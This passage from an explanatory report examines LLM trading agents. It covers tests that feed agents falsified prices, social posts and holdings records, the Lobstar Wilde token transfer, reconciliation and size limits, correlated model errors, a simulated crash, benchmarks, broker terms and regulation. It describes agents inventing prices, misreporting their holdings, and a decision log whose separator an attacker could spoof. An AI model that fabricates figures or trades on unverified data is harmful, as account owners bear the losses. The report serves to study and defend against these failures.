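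Another test combined false prices with social media posts that matched them. The adaptive agent saw Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, both down about 60%, and bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day's data showed Microsoft at about $521 and Apple at about $258, and the agent sold everything. A day later, it reported that it still held the nine Apple shares.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the model had lost track of its portfolio. But in their log, the agent also reported about $2,300 less cash than the day before, roughly the value of nine Apple shares, so it may have read a wrong record instead of inventing the shares.

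Comparing the $200 price with the previous close would have flagged it. Checking it against the social media posts would have seemed to confirm it, because the researchers had falsified both the price and the posts.

### False records of the agent's holdings

The largest loss came from false information about the agent's own account:

| False information | Agent | Return, sound data (%) | Return, false data (%) | Largest holding, sound data (%) | Largest holding, false data (%) |
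|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved trade history | Adaptive | 7.81 | 1.88 | 39 | 43 |
| Saved trade history | Procedural | 0.99 | −0.17 | 16 | 15 |
| Current holdings | Adaptive | 7.81 | 9.83 | 39 | 63 |
| Current holdings | Procedural | 0.91 | −61.02 | 19 | 100 |

In the third row, the adaptive agent's data always showed that it owned no shares of a particular stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose, and an owner who looked only at profits would not have noticed that the largest holding had grown to 63% of the portfolio.

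The procedural agent had the opposite problem. Its data always showed that it still owned a share, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later. The market rose, and the agent lost 61% of its money. Its positions averaged more than six times the value of the account.

A loss that large depends on the simulation's rules, because a broker that doesn't allow short selling would have refused the orders once the shares ran out. The test also covered only one month, with one published return for each condition. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details. Suppose the shares in the example portfolio trade at $51.00, so the holding is 10.1% of the portfolio and the agent has to sell six shares. If its record still shows 400 shares and the same other assets the next morning, it will sell six more. After 21 trading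 days at that price, it would have sold 126 shares instead of six.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency token but sent all the tokens it had. Its builder, Nik Pash, described the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote under the name pashpashpash.

Pash had given the agent a wallet (a blockchain account) containing $50,000. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

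Then an overlong tool name caused the model's provider to reject the whole conversation, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent's files survived, but it had never written its token balance in any of them. It read the transcripts of its earlier conversations and resumed giving tokens away, without learning that it already owned 52 million of them.

A stranger asked the agent for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent everything.

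The balance was correct and came straight from the wallet, so a record of its source would not have revealed the error. The agent bound the balance to the wrong quantity, taking the wallet's total for the size of one purchase. At Pash's valuation, $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 tokens, and the balance was about 1,500 times that.

Reports differ on how much the agent lost. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) give $441,000. Finder gives about a quarter of a million dollars and attributes that figure to the agent. These are paper values, but according to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

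The accounts also differ on the cause. Finder and the OECD entry, an AI-generated summary that isn't the organization's official view, attribute the error to a misread request. In Pash's account, the agent understood the request but got the amount wrong. Clearer instructions might prevent a misreading, but they wouldn't correct a mistake about what was in the wallet.

Pash's explanation is the most detailed, but it is his own reading of his agent's logs. Blockchain data can confirm the transfer but not the reason for it. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention brought in trading fees that helped lift the wallet above $300,000 within days.

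### Reconciling the record with the broker or ledger

Pash recommends checking the balance before and after each transaction. The size of the purchase is then

bought = balance after − balance before

In this case, the result would have been roughly 35,000 tokens. Software should do the subtraction and pass the result to the model, because a model given only the second balance can make the same mistake again.

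A trading agent needs a similar check, called *reconciliation*, for every holding. Before each order, software outside the model reads the number of shares from the broker and compares it with

expected holding = last confirmed holding + shares bought − shares sold

If the agent had 400 shares and the broker has confirmed the sale of six, the expected holding is 394. If the position tool still returns 400, the software should block the next sale.

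Comparing the reported position with trade confirmations works because the confirmations are a separate record. Reading the position again isn't enough, since a faulty tool can return the same false number twice. In *TradeTrap*, the log of executed trades stayed correct while the position data was false, so comparing the two should have exposed both kinds of false holding after the first trade. Yan and colleagues recommend verifying an agent's record of its account, but they didn't test any method for it.

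A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a stock split, a transfer by the owner, or a sale of six shares in which only four have sold so far. The software should therefore hold the order until it finds the cause. If it automatically replaced one number with the other, it might overwrite the correct one.

### Size limits outside the model

Reconciliation can miss an error that affects both records, so the operator also needs a limit on how much damage one order can do. A wallet that refused any transfer above $1,000 would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer, whatever balance the agent was working from. Finder reports that customers who connect an agent to Coinbase can already set a maximum trade size and keep the agent in an isolated sub-account.

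Finder argues that the account controls it reviewed would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde, because the agent wasn't a customer of those platforms and its mistake took only seconds. The speed of the mistake is a good reason not to rely on alerts or on an owner who checks the account. A limit in the wallet's own software would have worked without anyone reacting.

The limit has to be in code because an agent that misjudges its balance will misjudge whether it is obeying a written rule. Lobstar Wilde thought it was sending a few hundred dollars, so an instruction never to send more than $1,000 probably wouldn't have stopped it. According to SolanaFloor, Pash advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do. Developers who follow that advice could still put a limit in the wallet.

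A limit in dollars depends on the price, which may be false. If a feed gives $4.80 instead of $48.00, a $1,000 limit allows a sale of 208 shares instead of 20. The operator should set a second limit in shares. Limits on single orders also do little against a long series of small ones, like the repeated sales in *TradeTrap*. To guard against these, the operator should limit the daily total and block sales of more shares than the broker's records show.

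### Comparing two price feeds

A second price service can expose a false price before it reaches an order. Suppose the first service gives $48.00 and the second gives $51.00, both for the same share and with this morning's time:

| Price | Value of 400 shares | Share of portfolio | Sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48.00 | $19,200 | 9.6% | No |
| $51.00 | $20,400 | 10.1% | Yes |

The prices are more than 6% apart, and the holding reaches its limit at about $50.22, between the two. The software should block the figure and the order, and the agent can report: "Two price services give different prices. The holding is 9.6% of the portfolio at $48.00 and 10.1% at $51.00, so I can't tell whether it is over the limit. I placed no order."

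Averaging the prices would be a mistake, because if one service is right and the other wrong, the average is always wrong. Here the average would be $49.50, a price neither service gave. At that price the holding would come to 9.9%, and the agent would do nothing.

Reporting a price and placing an order need different tests. An operator might let the agent report a price if the two services agree to within 1%, but allow an order only if both prices also lead to the same decision. Prices of $50.10 and $50.40 are close enough to report the holding as "about 10%", but they fall on opposite sides of the limit. The size of the order can matter too. Prices of $52.00 and $55.00 both require a sale, but of 13 shares at the lower price and 32 at the higher.

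The software should also check whether the two prices refer to the same thing. If the $48.00 is yesterday's close and the $51.00 is the latest trade, both services are right, and the agent can use the $51.00.

Such mix-ups are common. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared figures for 1,000 American shares on 55 websites, collected an hour after the market closed on every weekday in July 2011. It also compared flight times on 38 other sites. Across both sets of data, the sites disagreed on 70% of the items. Nearly half of the conflicts came from ambiguity about what a figure meant, 20% from outdated data and 30% apparently from mistakes.

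The sites agreed much more closely on share prices than on ratios. On the day the researchers examined in detail, the sites gave an average of 2.21 different values for a share's last price, or 1.33 excluding one unreliable site. They gave an average of 6.89 for the price-to-earnings ratio, which websites can calculate in several ways. The researchers treated values that differed only slightly as the same. The data is old, but it suggests that an operator can require close agreement on prices, and should expect many false alarms if it requires the same for ratios.

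### When two sources share an origin

The same study gives reasons to distrust a value even when most sources agree on it. Across stocks and flights, only 70% of the items had the right value on more than half of the sites. Some sites also shared data with each other, and that data was often bad. The stock prices used to check the sites came from a vote among five popular financial sites, so an error shared by most of the five would have counted as correct.

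An agent that compared two of the websites that published Nasdaq's test data in 2017 would have found the same test price, $123.47, on both. Comparing two brokers can fail in the same way, since both may get their prices from the consolidated feed. Their agreement is good evidence that neither broker altered the price when passing it on, but little evidence that the feed was correct.

Suppose two services each give a false price in 1% of checks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.01% of checks, and rarely by the same amount. If half of each service's errors come from a shared feed, both will give the same false price in at least 0.5% of checks, 50 times as often.

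An operator has to find out where each service gets its data. A price directly from an exchange is a better check on the consolidated feed than another broker's copy of that feed. The previous close can't confirm today's price, but an agent that saved it before the fault began can use it to detect a large jump.

### Weighting claims by agreement

Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, built agreement into a trading system. Several language models separately gather reports on a company's accounts, market data, news and public sentiment. The system splits the reports into single claims and scores how similar they are. For two claims with numerical values *x* and *x′*, the score is

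*s* = *λ* × (similarity in meaning) + (1 − *λ*) × exp(−|*x* − *x′*|/*σ*)

The weight *λ* sets how much the wording counts, and *σ* sets how quickly the score falls as the numbers move apart. The system groups similar claims and gives a group more weight when its claims appear in more of the reports and closely resemble each other.

For prices of $48.00 and $51.00, the numerical part is 0.05 if *σ* is $1 but 0.74 if *σ* is $10. The two claims would be worded almost identically, so with a large *σ* the system could treat them as agreeing, even though they lead to opposite decisions in the example portfolio. A method that blends evidence this way can't replace a strict comparison before an order.

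The researchers tested the system on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia shares. With prices from early 2024, keeping only high-agreement claims raised the average return from roughly 10% to 26%. The largest fall from a peak also grew, from about 3% to 8%, so the return per point of loss stayed about the same. Other parts of the system, including a memory of past trades, later reduced the risk.

The models may have learned about early 2024 in training, so Li and colleagues also ran a daily simulation from 1 January to 18 February 2026, in which the system could use only information available at the time. They report better returns and lower risk than with single models, but the test covered just three large technology companies over seven weeks.

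Neither test measured whether the claims were true. A higher return could come from more accurate figures, larger positions or a lucky choice of shares. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can suppress correct evidence that only a minority of the models report, particularly in fast-moving markets. If two models have found an old price of $48.00 and the third has found the new price of $51.00, the method will favor the old one.

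Using different models doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. They estimated how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth from the average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. They come from three companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Ten smaller judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The formula measures lost independence and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. In this test, a majority of the three stronger models was right 93.3% of the time,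 barely more often than a single model.

Other tests of knowledge also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

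None of these three studies involved market data. The dependence can be even stronger for a price that comes from a tool, because models that correctly read the same false payload will all report the same false price. A second model can catch the first model's reading error, but only a separate source can show that the payload was wrong.

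## Do trading agents in use have these safeguards, and who bears the loss?

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, looked for controls such as size limits and second price feeds in 15 trading agents described in research papers since 2023. No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none describes an agent that both records where its news came from and checks it against a second source.

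### Controls missing from published designs

These findings come from the papers, so a working version of an agent may have a control that its paper doesn't mention. Wang and Saxena also checked the code of the seven designs that have made it public. None of the seven enforces a limit on the size of a holding or a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once its price falls to a set level) outside the model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report, so the model can invent that number just as it can invent a share price. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent that watches for risk, but its code contains neither.

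The seven releases are research prototypes that produce decisions or run backtests. None can place an order, so the missing limits are less alarming than they sound. The danger comes when a developer connects one of these prototypes to a brokerage account, assuming from the paper that the limits exist.

Prices can also go stale while an agent is deciding. Even in its fastest setup, TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach one decision. If an operator allows market orders only on prices no more than a few seconds old, the software has to fetch the price again after the model decides and check that the decision still holds.

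The code also handles failures and memory carelessly. When a company filing fails to download, one of FinRobot's tools passes the full error text to the model. This lets the model detect the failure, but it also exposes the user's secret access token for the data service. Four of the releases save the agent's memory to disk and reuse it without checking what was written there. In TradingAgents, the model can reproduce the marker that separates entries in its decision log, so an attacker's text could later pass for one of the agent's own decisions. An agent that worked out its holdings from such a log could make the same repeated trades as the agents in *TradeTrap*.

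A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the code reading, and its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. A text search, which used no model, confirmed that no release contained a call to a broker. Two people rated the papers, and their ratings are easier to dispute because a language model that rated the same papers disagreed with them on 53% of the judgments.

### A simulated crash

Wang and Saxena also estimated what the missing controls could cost if many agents traded the same share. They first gave three 2026 models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced headline claiming that the SEC was investigating the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

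The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock priced at $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and sold as often as the models had in the first test. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100, but could buy only a limited number of shares at once. Selling $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, about as much as it would for a thinly traded stock.

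The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 agents that behave like DeepSeek. In the last column, large sales by other traders start the crash:

| Control | False headline (%) | Crash started by others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 17.3 |
| A second source must confirm the headline | 0.1 | 17.3 |
| A cap on holdings, and no more trading after a 3% loss | 3.6 | 9.2 |
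| A ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sharp fall | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| All three controls | 0.1 | 9.2 |

The second source prevents the crash that the headline would have caused, but it doesn't help when the agents are reacting to real prices. The other two controls are based on prices and holdings, which a broker can observe without knowing the model's inputs.

The size of the effect depends on whether the agents act at nearly the same time. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 13% of runs instead of all of them. With 600 agents, however, it did so in 97%. A market with more buyers would also need more agents to crash it. The simulation therefore shows how such a crash could happen, but not how likely one is in a real market.

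In the simulations, stopping an agent from trading was safer than making it sell under a stop-loss, which made matters much worse. When every agent sold its holding after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. One was a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, which falsely reported that there had been explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the message named Obama, and in 96% when it said "the President" instead. Gemini apparently sold less often when Obama was named because it recognized the old hoax, not because it had judged whether the report was credible. GPT-5.6 Luna was more careful with this message and with a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held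 its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of those it wrote that the news needed confirmation.

None of this tests an invented price directly. Suppose the agent in the example portfolio makes up a price of $55.00 and sells 32 shares. The sale is too small to move the market, so it would not trigger the freeze, and it would not break a cap on holdings or a loss limit. The second-source rule in the simulation applied only to headlines, so the operator would have to extend it to prices.

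### What live trading benchmarks measure

Researchers have little reason to build these controls if the usual tests don't reward them. In their survey, Xia and colleagues counted how many of the 80 studies that tested whole trading systems reported certain good practices:

| Practice | Studies (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Keeping the test period separate from earlier data | 50 |
| Including companies that later failed or left the market | 48 |
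| Including trading costs | 47 |
| Stating how the test carries out orders | 47 |

These practices make reported returns more believable, but a study could follow all four without showing what its agent does when a price is missing. The survey does list "hallucination cascades" among the field's main obstacles.

Live benchmarks, unlike historical tests, use outcomes that the models can't have learned in training. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, where agents made one simulated trade a day at live prices in Tesla, BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum. The first results cover August and September 2025. The benchmark reports two measures of return, volatility, the largest fall from a peak, and the Sharpe ratio, which compares return with volatility. None of these measures counts missing data, unsupported figures or abstentions.

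Each day the agent has to answer BUY, SELL or HOLD. Qian and colleagues define HOLD as reflecting "neutrality or uncertainty", so the same answer covers an agent that sees no reason to trade and one that has no price. The benchmark calculates the daily return as

*r* = *w* × (*P*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁) / *P*ₜ₋₁

where *P*ₜ is the day's price and *w* is 1 for buying, −1 for selling and 0 for holding. Suppose the data is missing and the asset rises 2%. An agent that guesses and buys earns 2%, while one that admits it can't decide earns nothing. The guess would lose 2% if the asset fell, but over two months a lucky agent can easily finish ahead of an honest one.

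One agent in the results, DeepFundAgent, recorded exactly zero return and zero volatility on Bitcoin when it used Gemini 2.0 Flash. It apparently held every day. The results table marks the zero volatility in bold as the best in its column. The agent may have been cautious, but it may also have lacked data or failed to work at all, and the five measures can't distinguish these cases.

Another agent, HedgeFundAgent, had the same return on a given asset with all five models. On Tesla, for example, it lost 29.15% with each one. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to the agent's structure, in which 16 specialized sub-agents report to two managers. But the returns would also be identical if the agent took the same position every day regardless of its data, and the researchers note that it persistently bet on falling prices.

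As part of the benchmark, two people checked its news summaries for 20 days of share trading and 20 days of cryptocurrency trading. They found some errors in the dates, mostly because a link was current but the article behind it was one or two days old. Filtering the news before the agents see it makes the comparison between them fairer, but it also makes the benchmark a weaker test of how an agent would handle the unfiltered feed.

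*LiveTradeBench* has the same gap. It scored 21 models over 50 trading days on return, Sharpe ratio, largest fall, volatility and the share of days with a gain. Each day, a model has to divide its whole portfolio between cash and a fixed list of assets. A model without a price can move into cash or repeat its last allocation, but in the results both look like ordinary investment choices.

The researchers also had a language model label whether the agents' written reasoning for each day mentioned prices, news or the portfolio. These labels show which kinds of information the agents referred to, but not whether the figures were right.

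One of their experiments suggests that returns are a poor way to detect old data. They recalculated the results as if each decision had taken effect several days late. With a two-day delay, average returns on shares barely changed, rising by 0.03%. On prediction markets, where prices react faster to news, delays lowered returns by about 2%. An agent using two-day-old share data might therefore earn almost the same returns as one using current data.

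A benchmark could measure the problem by removing the price on some days and adding a fourth answer, "I can't decide because data is missing".

### What brokers offer

Brokers give customers several ways to control an agent. Finder's *Best agentic trading platforms* describes Webull as open to a wide range of outside agents and suitable for testing them in a read-only mode, in which they can't trade. SoFi bought Composer, whose AI helps customers write a strategy as a set of fixed rules that then run automatically, according to PYMNTS's *SoFi Ventures Into AI Investing With Composer Acquisition*.

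| Broker | What the AI does | Controls for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Trades, as Robinhood's own agent or one the customer connects | Separate account, approval of each trade by default |
| Public | Carries out instructions given in plain language | Confirmation screens, a log of every action, a way to pause the agent |
| SoFi | Helps write fixed rules | A view of the rules and their past performance before they start |
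| Webull | Trades, as an agent the customer connects | Read-only testing |
| Coinbase | Trades, as an agent the customer connects | Maximum trade size, isolated sub-account |

None of these controls checks whether a price came from a tool. SoFi's approach comes closest to preventing invented prices, because it uses fixed rules rather than a language model that could make up a missing price. SoFi's chief executive told Barron's that the product does not give an AI agent full control, according to the Miami Herald's *SoFi Makes Major AI Investing Move*. The rules still need correct data, and badly written code can treat a missing price as zero.

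Robinhood limits an agent's orders to a separate account, so the most it can usually lose is the money the customer puts there. But the agent can read the holdings and balances in all of the customer's accounts, which creates a new risk that it will attribute a figure to the wrong account. Suppose the 400 shares, worth $19,200, are in the customer's main account, and the agent's own account holds $20,000. If the agent divides the value of the shares by the balance of its own account, it will report that the shares make up 96% of the portfolio.

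Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product's main page, says that by default the customer must approve each trade. The customer can also tell the agent to act without asking. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, but the order has already gone out by then.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* warns that testers who turn approvals off and let the agent trade automatically may not see the quotes they would normally see when placing an order. An owner who saw a quote of $48.00 beside the agent's figure of $55.00 would probably stop the sale. The agreement covers employees who tested the company's own agent before its release, so the customer terms may differ.

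The same agreement lists the data the agent can use, including live prices, previous closes and whether trading in a share has stopped. Knowing that trading has stopped could help an agent explain why a price is missing. The agent also keeps a memory, based partly on the customer's holdings, that influences its later trades. Testers can ask to see the memory and correct it.

Public describes its agents as more tightly bound to the customer's instructions. It promises in its announcement, published in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, that an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do". Public turns each instruction into one or more confirmation screens, which the customer has to review. Some recurring trades then run only when certain conditions are met. A customer who confirms a rule such as "sell above 10%" can't also confirm the future prices the agent will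 apply it to.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the agent sells the 32 shares at $48.00 because it invented a price of $55.00, and the shares later rise to $60.00. The owner misses a gain of $384 and may owe tax on the sale. Under Robinhood's terms, the owner bears this loss. The company does not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or complete, accepts no responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions, and does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents that customers connect.

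Robinhood warns that agents can "act on incomplete or outdated information", but its terms don't distinguish between a model that acted despite a clear error message and a broker's price tool that returned a success status with no price. The customer "assumes all risk" in either case. A customer could still argue that the broker should be liable for its own faulty tool, and the disclaimer alone doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed.

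The employee agreement is more specific about the risk, listing "fabricated" output as something the agent may produce. It makes the tester responsible for checking information before relying on it. The agent runs on a model from Anthropic, and Robinhood states that it does not write or endorse the agent's answers. Even when a broker offers an agent in its own app, the terms can therefore leave the user to bear the losses.

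Public's terms are similar. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Public does not guarantee the accuracy of AI-generated content, and customers use it at their own risk.

A customer who complains will need evidence. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did. Comparing them would help if the agent had sold the wrong share. But the sale of the 32 shares would appear to match the instruction, so the staff would also need the payload from the price tool. A customer who connects an outside agent should therefore keep a copy of every payload.

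### Which rules cover a customer's agent

Financial rules already require some firms to have the limits that the published designs lack. Wang and Saxena point to two such rules. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the European Union, the RTS 6 standards require firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

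The American rule covers orders from a customer's agent because it puts the duty on the broker, whoever or whatever wrote the order. If an agent with a $200,000 account misplaced a decimal point and tried to buy $2 million of stock, the broker's limits should stop it. But the sale of 32 shares, an ordinary order for about $1,500, would pass, because the limit applies to the order's size and the broker doesn't have to ask where the agent got its price.

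RTS 6 applies to investment firms, so a firm that uses a language model for algorithmic trading must meet its standards, but a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account generally does not have to. The customer's off switch may also be weaker than the one RTS 6 requires. Under Robinhood's employee agreement, pausing the agent stops new orders but does not cancel orders already sent.

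Firms may not be well prepared either. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The survey covered banks' AI models in general, so it doesn't show how many trading firms break these rules.

In June 2026, the American lawmakers Foster and Sherman (2026) raised concerns in *Request for Information re Agentic Trading* about investor protection, the duties of brokers and the accountability of AI developers. They noted that brokers let customers connect outside agents but decline to supervise the agents or guarantee their output. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the lawmakers also asked whether Congress needs to act.

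For now, the market access rule would require a broker to stop an agent's order if it is too large for the account. But neither that rule's credit and capital limits nor the terms of Robinhood and Public require anyone except the customer to check that the agent based the order on a real price.
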